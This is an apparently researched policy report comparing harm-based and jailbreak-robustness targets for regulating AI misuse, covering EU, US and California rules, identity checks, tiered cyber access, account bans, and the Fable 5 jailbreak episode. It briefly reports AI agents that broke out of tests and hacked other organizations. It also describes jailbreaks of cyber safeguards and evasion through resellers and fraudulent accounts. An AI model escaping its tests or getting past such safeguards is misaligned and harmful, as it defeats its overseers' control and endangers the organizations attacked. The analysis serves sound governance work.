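Actual harm counts as evidence in this system. If a model contributes to someone's death, the company must report it within 10 days of learning of the model's involvement. The deadline is 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 2 days for a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents and near misses can also require the company to redo its assessment. The Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so companies have less reason to avoid looking for misuse, but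 courts could still use the underlying facts in a lawsuit.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties behind the Code. It can demand information, access a model to test it, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Commission prefers to start with technical discussions and use these powers if those aren't enough. It can fine a company for breaching a duty whether or not anyone has been hurt, so these fines differ from penalties under a harm-based target, which would depend on the harm done.

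The first cases may reveal little about which misuse defenses the Commission values. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December 2026 or January 2027. These concern AI agents that broke out of tests and hacked other organizations, rather than misuse by customers. The Commission's requests for information may still be relevant in part, because they also covered how companies monitor the use of their models, as *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports, citing Euronews.

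### American guidance, law and proposals

The American guidance closest to a harm target is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a voluntary draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It asks developers to estimate the likelihood and impact of each kind of misuse, counting only the risk that a model adds to existing tools. It also asks them to consider how many people might attempt the misuse, what motivates them, which physical materials they would need, and how well society could defend itself. These correspond to most of the factors in the earlier formula for expected harm.

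NIST's draft guidance combines this estimate with tests of safeguards. Testers should try to reach a specific harmful goal under realistic conditions. If real attackers would have more time or skill, the developer should give the testers extra help or an easier task. The developer should also consider whether instructions for getting around its safeguards might become public. It then uses the results to decide whether and how to release the model. The guidance is voluntary, so it shows how a regulator could combine the targets but not whether companies would spend differently.

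*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) is binding, but it lets developers decide most of what their safety frameworks contain. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than a set amount of computation must publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's capability thresholds, its "mitigations", and how it uses third parties to check that the mitigations work. The law doesn't specify which mitigations to use or how well they must perform. A California State Assembly analysis describes this as a "very light-touch approach" focused on transparency.

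SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. But the law sets no maximum probability for such an incident. A developer could publish a framework that tolerates a fairly high risk and comply by following it honestly.

This definition covers expert-level help with a biological weapon, but it covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. A criminal who used a model's help while directing each step of a hack would apparently fall outside it. SB 53 also excludes information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (the kind of large general-purpose model behind chatbots), such as a library book. A developer therefore can't claim under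 SB 53, as it could on Anthropic's severity scale, that its model's answers are harmless because another AI model would give them too.

The federal government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They are to hire outside auditors by December 31 and have set dates in January 2027 for internal-control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The White House is considering whether to make the accord binding (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

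The January standards could favor either kind of defense. An auditor with access to a company's records could check how quickly staff review suspicious accounts and how many banned users return, which an outside prompt tester can't see. If the standards instead required a summary of safeguard tests, the audit would mostly repeat a robustness target. The choice of auditors also matters a lot. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the accord's arrangements for independent assessment a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's company sells accredited audits of this kind, so it would benefit from stricter requirements.

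A bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, whose confidential text Politico published in October 2026, applies a harm test to its strongest power. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk (The Next Web, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). A high attack success rate alone would probably not be enough, because the government would also have to show that a catastrophe was likely to follow soon. The bill would not require evaluators to have a license. It would override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part.

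The table shows how each rule or proposal treats the four defenses that a prompt test measures poorly.

| Rule or proposal | Identity checks | Tiered access | Account monitoring | Capability withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Implied by "vetted users" | Listed as an example | Partly: covers monitoring of use but doesn't list bans | Yes: required if the risk is otherwise unacceptable |
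| NIST draft | Could lower the risk estimate | Could lower the risk estimate | Yes: monitoring and responding to misuse is an objective | Yes: part of the decision to release |
| SB 53 | If the developer's own framework includes them | If the developer's own framework includes it | If the developer's own framework includes it | Considered in the decision to release |
| White House accord | Depends on standards due in January 2027 | Depends on the same standards | Depends on the same standards | Depends on the same standards |
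| Anthropic bill | Could be evidence against an imminent risk | Could be evidence against an imminent risk | Could be evidence against an imminent risk | Could be evidence against an imminent risk |

Most entries in the table mean only that a developer may cite the defense in its favor. No rule in the table specifies how much credit an identity check earns, or how much jailbreak resistance it could replace. A developer that improves its classifier can show a regulator a lower attack success rate, but there is no comparable standard figure for better identity checks, even where the rule allows the developer to claim credit for them.

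### Regulating developers instead of models

Whether account-level defenses count also depends on what a rule regulates. Many AI rules apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that rules should instead apply to developers, based for example on how much they spend on AI research and development. Training computation has become a less reliable guide to what a model can do, because developers increasingly improve models in other ways. Some risks also come from the company as a whole, such as poor security around its research or careless use of its unreleased models.

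Their argument is about which companies a rule should cover, so a regulator could combine it with either target. But it suits defenses that belong more to a company than to a model. For example, OpenAI's policy on when to call the police, which became important after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, doesn't depend on which version of ChatGPT a person uses. Similarly, someone banned from one of a developer's products might try another. A regulator who examined the whole company could check whether the ban applied to both, while one who examined each model separately might miss the second account.

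Current rules mix the two approaches. The EU Code covers models, not the wider systems built around them, but companies must consider those systems when they assess risk. SB 53 uses training computation to determine which models it covers and revenue to determine which developers have the most duties. It requires each large developer to have a framework that covers all its most powerful models. The White House accord is an agreement with companies.

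Rules based on a company's size would miss a small developer with a dangerous model. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that the state may then need another law. Rules for developers also do little about people who run open-weight models on their own computers.

### Whether companies would rely on the vaguer part

The main objection to a combined rule is that a developer could satisfy whichever part is vaguer. A developer that failed a prompt test could say that its identity checks kept the remaining harm low, and a regulator might be unable to disprove this. The developer would get the flexibility of a harm target without having to prove that harm was low. The EU Code is open to this objection because a developer may describe a risk as "moderate", judge it against its own criteria, and argue that its release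 strategy makes its safeguards "sufficiently robust".

Supporters can reply that this happens only if one part can substitute for the other. In the worked example, the floor limited the damage from the developer's mistake about its identity checks only because the regulator wouldn't accept a low harm forecast in place of the test result. Anthropic's severity scale has a similar safeguard, since judgment can raise a jailbreak's level above the calculated one but can't lower it. A regulator could likewise let its assessment of residual harm add requirements to the robustness floor but not remove any.

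That reply works for services open to the public, but a developer would still fail a strict floor even if the vetted laboratories using its model never misused it. The regulator could make exceptions, but only for defenses that someone has tested. For example, a company could offer a less robust model to vetted customers if an independent team had tried to get through the vetting and failed. A forecast that few of its customers would be dangerous wouldn't be enough.

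The Commission's new powers somewhat weaken the objection in Europe, because the Commission can test a model itself instead of accepting the company's account of its safeguards. It would have more trouble checking how many people want to misuse the model or how quickly banned users return. In the United States, the companies' January standards could settle part of the question by stating whether an auditor may accept a low forecast of harm when a safeguard has failed its test.

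## Do identity checks, tiered access and account bans stop misusers?

A harm target gives a developer credit for checking identities, vetting users and banning accounts. If these defenses don't stop misusers, the developer doesn't deserve the credit, and a regulator might do better to count successful jailbreaks. Companies and researchers have described in detail how these defenses work, but have published much less about how many misusers the defenses stop.

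### What an identity check verifies

A developer who knows a user's name still doesn't know what the user intends. Two proposals from early 2026 try to narrow this gap by adding checks on who will vouch for the user and why the user needs the tool. Both cover biological AI tools, not general chatbots. These tools are models trained on biological data for tasks such as designing proteins or predicting how a virus behaves.

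Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue in *Know Your Scientist* that screening works badly for these tools. Software can compare a new protein with known pathogens, but a novel design may not resemble any of them, and scientists can't yet reliably predict whether such a design is dangerous. They conclude that the organization hosting the tool should ask whether it trusts the user, much as a bank does with its customers.

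They propose three "tiers", which are layers of checking and not levels of access:

1. A researcher applies through a university, company laboratory or other research institution, which confirms the person's identity and role and vouches for the planned use. The host decides which institutions to trust. It refuses anyone on government sanctions and terrorism lists and anyone convicted of a biological weapons crime.
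2. The host screens what the tool produces. If a design looks dangerous and doesn't fit the user's stated purpose, the host can freeze it until someone has reviewed it.
3. The host watches each user's behavior over time. A person must review the evidence before the host suspends anyone.

A user's stated purpose helps the host interpret an alarm. A scientist developing influenza vaccines will naturally produce designs that resemble viral proteins, so a reviewer would let the work continue. The same designs would be suspicious from someone who had said they were studying mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy.

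An institution that repeatedly vouches for people who break the rules could lose access for all its staff, which gives it a reason to vet people carefully. Feldman and colleagues also want hosts to share a list of the users they have excluded. Without one, a person banned by one host could go to another.

They acknowledge that the scheme fails if anyone can download the tool, and that a government could set up a front institution to vouch for its agents. The scheme would also have difficulty stopping a real scientist who misused a tool slowly and carefully. The FBI concluded that such a scientist, who worked at a government biodefense laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001.

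The scheme would be hard to extend to chatbots. Feldman and colleagues argue that people outside research institutions have little reason to use the most dangerous biological tools on their own, but accept that the general public has many legitimate uses for chatbots. No institution could vouch for hundreds of millions of users the way a university can vouch for its virologists.

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) recommends different checks depending on how dangerous the tool is. Carter and Butchello wrote it for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, after interviewing developers, funders and biosecurity experts.

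| Risk level of the tool | Who may download the full model | Who may use it on the host's servers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4 (high) | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it |

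To count as identifiable and legitimate, a user needs a working email address or phone number and a link to a relevant institution or group. To show a reason for access, the user might also join a video call or show government identification, and point to publications or other evidence that they are a scientist. The host might check a specific project by reading grant documents or contacting a colleague who knows about the work.

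The framework allows lighter identity checks for users on the host's servers if the host monitors them afterward. The host can keep its safeguards in place on its own servers, but someone who has downloaded the model can remove the safeguards and pass the model on. A regulator who gave credit for the identity check alone would misjudge both hosted and downloaded access.

These checks vary a lot in strength. Asking for an email address and an affiliation would stop few determined people. Carter and Butchello note that suppliers of synthetic DNA often go further than level 4 when a customer orders a dangerous sequence, for example by requiring signed approval from the institution's biosafety officer. But suppliers don't always ask. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reports in *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* that it ordered a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome and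 received it at its coworking office without being asked any questions. One order can't establish how often suppliers skip the check.

Identity checks for biological AI are still mostly proposals. *BioTIER* (2026), the paper on SecureBio's refusal benchmark, reports that nobody has systematically verified users by institutional affiliation for AI biosecurity. It lists shared passwords, faked credentials and the difficulty of verifying intent among the obstacles. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, finds that there are no binding rules on verifying who uses these models and that customer checks are inconsistent among cloud companies.

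Identity checks also don't restrict the many tools that anyone can already download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that judged 23% of the highest-performing biological tools to have high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source. In a separate survey of 375 biological AI tools, only 3% had any safeguards.

### Tiered access for security work

Tiered access has gone much further in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request to find weaknesses in code looks the same whether the programmer plans to repair them or exploit them. Refusing the request obstructs people who defend computer systems, but answering it may help attackers. OpenAI therefore decided to relax some safeguards for people it had vetted.

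According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the company's classifiers began blocking fewer requests from vetted users that May for tasks such as analyzing malicious software and confirming that a fix works. OpenAI still blocked help with stealing passwords, deploying malicious software and attacking other people's systems.

OpenAI now calls the program Daybreak and divides it into two tiers. OpenAI says Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, such as responding to attacks, and Daybreak Red is for authorized attempts to break into a system to test it. Blue relaxes the safeguards on some models but usually not on the most capable, such as GPT-6.2 Astra. Red relaxes them on those models too and gives access to specialized security models, although the newest, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval. Individuals can apply only for Blue.

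OpenAI says an individual applying for trusted cyber access must have a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device for logging in. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the applicant must then pass an identity check, which includes a government ID. Nobody can copy the credential stored on the key, so a thief who has only the user's password can't log in. The key doesn't stop an applicant who lied or who lets someone else use the account.

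Anthropic expanded a similar program in October 2026. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's publicly available models block most cybersecurity work, and vetted users can apply for one of three tiers with fewer restrictions. Its help page, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, gives the conditions:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
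|---|---|---|---|
| Work it opens | Analyzing malicious software, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Authorized break-in tests and building tools for them | Authorized break-in tests of systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| What Anthropic checks | Identity or business registration, and a description of the work | Also evidence of real security work, such as accreditation or past test reports | Also authority to test such systems; reviewed with the US government |
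| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None set |

Every tier gives access to Anthropic's Mythos models, which the company doesn't offer to the general public. To limit what a thief could do with a stolen login, Anthropic requires members who connect their own software to Claude to replace their access keys at least every seven days, and from December 15, 2026 the lowest tier will stop accepting long-lived keys. Members generally have to let Anthropic keep records of their use to look for misuse, although some organizations are exempt.

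Tiered access can increase or reduce harm, depending on which safeguards everyone would face without it. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model for hacking. With strict safeguards for everyone, 5% of them get what they need, or 50 people. With looser safeguards for everyone, 20% do, or 200 people. If the developer relaxes the strict safeguards only for vetted users, and 2% of the misusers pass the vetting and get everything they ask for, then 20 misusers succeed inside the program and 49 outside it. The total of 69 is more than with strict safeguards for everyone, but fewer than with looser ones.

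Tiered access is therefore much safer in this invented example than loose safeguards for everyone, but slightly less safe than strict ones. Its main advantage over strict safeguards is that legitimate users can get their work done, and some of that work prevents attacks. To judge a developer's program, a regulator would need to know what the developer would otherwise offer the public and how many misusers pass the vetting. Neither company's description of its program gives the number of misusers who pass. OpenAI tells applicants in *Request Daybreak Access* that its measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

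### What account monitoring has caught

Much of the public evidence on account monitoring comes from developers' own threat reports. These reports describe real misusers, but each company chooses which cases to publish.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report: August 2025* describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts when it discovered the operation, but the criminal had already stolen the data. It also built a classifier to detect similar activity.

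Monitoring may have worked somewhat better against a spying operation that Anthropic described that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The company noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group had tried to break into about 30 organizations and succeeded in a few cases. Over ten days, Anthropic investigated the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organizations. The bans probably cut the operation short, but nobody knows how many more break-ins would have succeeded without them.

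OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of misusers since February 2024, or about two a month. It found that they mostly used AI to speed up familiar methods, not to gain new attack abilities. Google reached a similar conclusion about Gemini in *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), which describes use by government-backed groups from more than 20 countries. If these companies are right, AI gave little uplift in most of the cases they caught, so each ban probably prevented little harm.

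The number of bans is a poor measure of success. A company that bans 1,000 accounts may have caught nearly all its misusers or 1% of them. The number could rise because detection improved or because more people were misusing the model. To distinguish these cases, a regulator would need an estimate of how many misusers the company missed. The company could get one by having testers imitate misusers and counting how many it catches.

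Finding a misuser early also isn't enough if a ban is the only response. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter about eight months before the killings, but the shooter opened a second account. In the espionage case, Anthropic also warned affected organizations and worked with the authorities. A warning can help a victim even if the attacker returns to the service, so a harm target should reward a company's other responses as well as the ban.

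### Fraudulent accounts and resold access

Some misusers expect to lose accounts to bans and keep replacing them. Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which they could use to train their own models. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned.

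These were well-funded companies with a commercial purpose, so their success is weak evidence of whether a lone criminal could do the same. But they relied on commercial services that resell access to AI models, and such services can also sell to criminals.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks between September and November 2026, Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. Attackers were combining widely available hacking software with either cheap, capable open models or models accessed through "illegal API resellers". These resellers pass their customers' requests to the developer through their own API access, so the customers don't need an account with the developer.

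Resale defeats an identity check because the developer has checked the reseller, not the person making the request. OpenAI's ID check for its API had a related gap. It verified organizations but not their individual users, as an analyst pointed out in IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (April 2025). Resale also makes bans less effective. To block one customer's requests, a developer may have to cut off the reseller's whole account, and the reseller can move its customers to another account.

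The British agency's findings have two possible explanations. Attackers may be buying from resellers and using open models because developers have made direct access harder, which would mean the defenses have raised attackers' costs without stopping them. Or attackers may prefer whatever is cheapest. The agency also said that the tools made attacks faster and less expensive but gave attackers no new capability. So even a defense that only raised the price of access might prevent some attacks by reducing those savings.

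Developers have begun to restrict the resale of access. Members of OpenAI's Daybreak program may not resell their access or pass it on. Anthropic requires security firms to get separate approval before using their vetted access to serve clients, and it doesn't yet approve products that let those clients send their own requests to the model.

OpenAI has also tightened its rules for ordinary accounts. According to *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心, the company began limiting how many paid accounts can share a device or payment card in early November. New usage policies, due to take effect on November 20, required intermediaries to get approval before offering access to its models. Both rules would make it harder to run thousands of accounts, at least for a reseller who couldn't easily get more cards and devices.

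On November 8, users complained on social media that OpenAI was banning accounts in large numbers. 机器之心 reports that many of those affected had resold access or shared accounts, but others said they had only used the service themselves. OpenAI hadn't confirmed or explained the bans when the article appeared, so it's unclear from the complaints how many bans, if any, were mistakes. The article also describes an earlier case in which OpenAI banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse", then apologized and restored the account 11 days later.

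### The experience of banks

Banks have checked customers' identities for decades to prevent *money laundering*, disguising the proceeds of crime as legitimate income. They must also monitor transactions and report suspicious ones to the authorities. Feldman and colleagues present these rules as a proven model for AI. Much of their case is that banks can check every customer and still process enormous numbers of payments, which shows that the checks are practical but not whether they stop criminals.

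Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?*, estimates that anti-money laundering rules affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances, and finds that compliance costs more than 100 times as much as the authorities recover from criminals. If identity checks for AI performed as badly, a harm target that rewarded them would waste a lot of money.

Pol's estimate can be challenged on the grounds that too little is known to make one. Levi, Reuter and Halliday questioned in *Can the AML system be evaluated without better data?* (2018) whether the available figures could support a judgment on the whole system. Estimates of criminal income are especially uncertain, but the rules would still do poorly on Pol's measure if criminals earned only half as much as he assumed, because the share affected would double and still be below 0.2%.

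A better reply is that money recovered is the wrong measure. Suppose bank checks force criminals to hire professional launderers, who charge 15% of the money instead of 5%. Criminals then keep 85% of their income instead of 95%, and some crimes are no longer profitable. Pol's figure would not include this benefit, because the authorities haven't recovered any money. Checks can also help investigators after a crime by showing who owned an account. Similarly, the number of AI misusers caught leaves out people who never tried because they would have had to show a passport.

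The comparison with banks understates how well identity checks can stop some misusers. Organized criminals launder money regularly and can pay specialists to get around banks' checks, but a lone person planning an attack usually has neither the money nor the contacts. Hosts of dangerous biological tools also have far fewer legitimate users than banks do, so they can examine each one more closely.

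In other ways, AI companies are worse placed than banks. Most countries legally require banks to check their customers, so a criminal turned away by one bank will face similar checks at the next, but a misuser turned away by an AI company can download an open model. Laundering a large sum also usually leaves a trail of transactions, whereas a misuser may need only a few answers from a model.

### What the checks cost honest users

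Identity checks require people to give up private information. Anthropic may ask individual applicants to its program for a government photo ID and a live selfie, and it generally keeps records of what members do with the model. A security researcher's requests may reveal unrepaired flaws in an employer's systems. In biology, one person Carter and Butchello interviewed said some scientists may hesitate to identify themselves because they fear their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

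Collections of identity documents also attract thieves. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs through a company that handled some of its customer support. A developer that checked every user would hold far more documents, or pay another company to hold them. Thieves could use documents stolen from one company to pass another's identity checks. A harm target that counted only misuse of AI would leave out the harm from such a theft.

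The checks also exclude some people they should admit. Carter and Butchello warn that tests of legitimacy often favor well-known, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. A scientist there may have fewer publications and an employer the reviewer has never heard of. Carter and Butchello report calls for flexible criteria and human decision-makers, but this makes the checks slower and more expensive. Small developers may find it hard to maintain even a simple registration system when staff leave.

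Independent security researchers face similar barriers. They can't apply for the higher tiers at OpenAI or Anthropic. A small testing firm without recognized credentials can apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access, but only if it has been in business for at least a year, employs at least two testers with professional certificates and can show evidence of recent work. These rules make it harder for criminals to use a fake company, but also keep out honest new firms.

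Foreign researchers may be unable to get access, because Daybreak isn't available in every region. Rejected applicants may not learn why, because OpenAI's support staff can't explain the checks behind a decision, and the staff can't overrule it either. OpenAI also had to correct a fault in its verification process, and it removed access from the individual accounts affected. Those users had to reapply, with no guarantee of regaining access.

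Excluding honest researchers can increase the harm from misuse. If an independent researcher would have found and reported a flaw in widely used software, excluding them leaves the flaw for an attacker to find. A full forecast of harm would include this effect. A developer that forecast only how many criminals its checks kept out would miss it and probably make the checks too strict.

### Which misusers each defense is likely to stop

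Identity checks probably work best against people who act on impulse or depend on staying anonymous. Someone who is only curious about how to hurt people may stop when asked for a passport. Someone planning harm alone may be willing to show one, since a passport doesn't reveal intentions, but would have much more trouble persuading a university to vouch for the work. Feldman and colleagues likewise expect their scheme to be strongest against lone actors.

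Organized criminals can buy accounts or go through resellers, so identity checks and bans mostly raise their costs. The added cost prevents some harm if they run many cheap frauds with small profits. It matters less to a gang that expects a ransom of $500,000, because even an expensive account would be a small part of its budget.

State-backed groups can afford front companies and many accounts. The strictest tiers may still slow them, since a front company would need a believable history of security work, and the US government helps review applications for Anthropic's highest tier. For lower tiers and public services, monitoring is more useful against these groups than vetting, because it can lead to warnings for their targets.

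A vetted employee who decides to misuse a model has already passed the identity check. Tiered access may help this person by removing refusals that would have got in the way. Monitoring is then the main defense, and knowing the user's identity makes it more effective, because investigators can find the person and the employer can act. Developers that relax safeguards for vetted users should therefore monitor those users more closely than the public.

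All these judgments rest on reasoning and individual cases. Randomly assigning some users to stricter checks would provide better evidence, but wouldn't reveal much about misuse as rare as a biological attack. More practically, a developer could hire a team to try to pass its identity checks under false pretenses, as Clymer and colleagues suggest. It could also report what share of banned users return and how long they take, the figure that decided between the two defenses in the earlier worked example. An auditor could check this against the company's records, although the records would miss users who return without being recognized.

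A regulator could also track the price of resold access without the developer's help. If OpenAI's limits on devices and payment cards work, resellers should have to charge more for its models than before November 2026, after adjusting for changes in OpenAI's own prices. If the adjusted price hasn't changed, the limits have probably cost resellers very little.

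## Does resistance to jailbreaks lower misuse?

A regulator who rewards a low attack success rate assumes that people do less harm with a model when fewer attacks on it succeed. Nobody has tested this directly. A fair test would need two equally capable models with different safeguards, and a count of the harm people did with each. The closest thing to a case study is from June 2026, when the US government acted against a model because of a reported jailbreak.

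### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive mentioned the finding to White House officials on June 11, during a call about something else, and then spoke to the treasury secretary. The next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or remove the model.

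That evening the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a license. Mythos 5 is a version of the same model offered to selected organizations with fewer safeguards. American export rules treat giving a controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even within the United States, so the order applied to some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. A briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

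Officials reportedly insisted on safeguards nobody could bypass. Herrera and Nolan attribute this to press accounts, so the exact demand is uncertain. A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that if such safeguards proved impossible, a better attitude from Anthropic might be enough.

Taken literally, the demand was a robustness target with an allowed attack success rate of zero. No developer can currently meet that target by spending more, since the UK's AI Security Institute had found ways past every leading system it tested. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases. A target of zero therefore rewards only one defense, keeping the model off the market.

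The government settled for less when it lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, Anthropic says, the model may give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

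### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

The two sides disagreed about how much the jailbreak unlocked. Administration officials said in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. If so, anyone who learned the technique could have used abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous for the public. At launch, Anthropic had warned that the cyber and biology abilities of such models posed a substantial risk of uplift.

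Officials also thought Anthropic had responded badly. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the administration then reluctantly imposed the controls (Fortune, 2026). One official complained to Axios that Anthropic had released the model knowing a jailbreak could happen. Sources close to the company deny that it refused to fix anything, and Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved the release.

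Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic's case rests on a test in which it gave other models the same work. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to its strongest models.

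More than 100 security experts made a similar argument in an open letter to the government. They wrote that Anthropic's strongest models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that the jailbreak had enabled only a review of code for security problems. They wanted restrictions to be based on scientific evidence and a transparent process. SC Media counted 126 signatures, at least 26 of them from current or former heads of corporate security. It also quoted two critics. Davi Ottenheimer pointed out that some signatories had previously described the same family of models as a threat. Zack Korman thought the letter contradicted itself, and noted that most defenders couldn't use Mythos.

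Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic asked to review Amazon's report, went further and said that Anthropic couldn't meaningfully fix the weakness, and that any attempt would make the model less useful for defense (Kahn, 2026, *Fix this code*). She and the other signatories have an interest in keeping tools that their profession uses. They also know better than most people what an attacker could already do without Fable 5.

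The public evidence supports Anthropic's account of Amazon's report better than the officials', because other people can repeat Anthropic's comparison, while the officials' account comes from anonymous briefings. But a comparison based on one report can't rule out that the five other companies found something worse. Officials also had to decide within days of the launch, when nobody could be sure how broadly the technique would work.

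Anthropic adds that the Commerce Department's AI testing center examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, one part of the department thought highly of safeguards that had just led to the model's removal from the market.

### What the demand rewarded

The new classifier's 99% figure applies to only one technique, and an attacker can try others. It also isn't clear that the classifier prevented any harm. When it blocks a request, the service passes the request to Opus 4.8, which, according to Anthropic, could find the same flaws and reproduce the same demonstration. Unless Opus 4.8's safeguards stop the request, the attacker gets much the same answer, and the attack success rate on Fable 5 would fall sharply while harm stayed about the same.

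The repair also had a drawback, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose 10 of every million coding requests come from attackers, and a stricter classifier blocks an extra 0.5% of the harmless ones. Per million requests, it stops at most 10 malicious ones and blocks about 5,000 harmless ones, or at least 500 for each attack stopped. That might be worthwhile if each attack would have crippled a hospital, but not if the attackers can get the same help from a weaker model, especially if some of the blocked programmers were fixing flaws.

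Anthropic's design made a reported failure more likely, because it deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that it believes are harmless. It calls these requests a *safety margin*. A jailbreak usually gets only requests in this margin past the classifiers, and it takes a more serious one to get harmful requests through. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and says that all the jailbreaks reported by the end of June worked only for requests in the margin or requests of ambiguous purpose.

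A crude robustness score that counts every blocked request testers manage to get answered would penalize cautious developers. Suppose two developers protect the most dangerous abilities equally well, but only one also blocks a wide range of harmless requests. Testers would find more failures at that developer simply because it blocks more. The other developer answers those harmless requests for anyone who asks, so they would add no failures to its score.

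Anthropic later relaxed its restrictions. According to its *Made with Fable 5.1*, the public can use that successor model to find software flaws, though not to develop exploits for them. Anthropic expected its cyber safeguards to intervene about 60% less often in an average session with its programming tool. Much of what Amazon's researchers needed a bypass to obtain in June is now available without one. Obtaining it no longer counts as a successful attack, although an attacker gets at least as much as before. A regulator that used robustness scores would therefore have to write the list of forbidden requests itself, because a developer that wrote its own could improve its score by shortening the list.

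The government's terms for lifting the controls went beyond robustness. In his public notice, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export law, diversion means a product reaching people the controls are supposed to exclude. In a letter seen by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, Lutnick noted that Anthropic had agreed to report malicious activity to the government, and he reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Reporting malicious activity depends on account monitoring, which would not have counted toward meeting the original demand.

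### What a harm test would have asked

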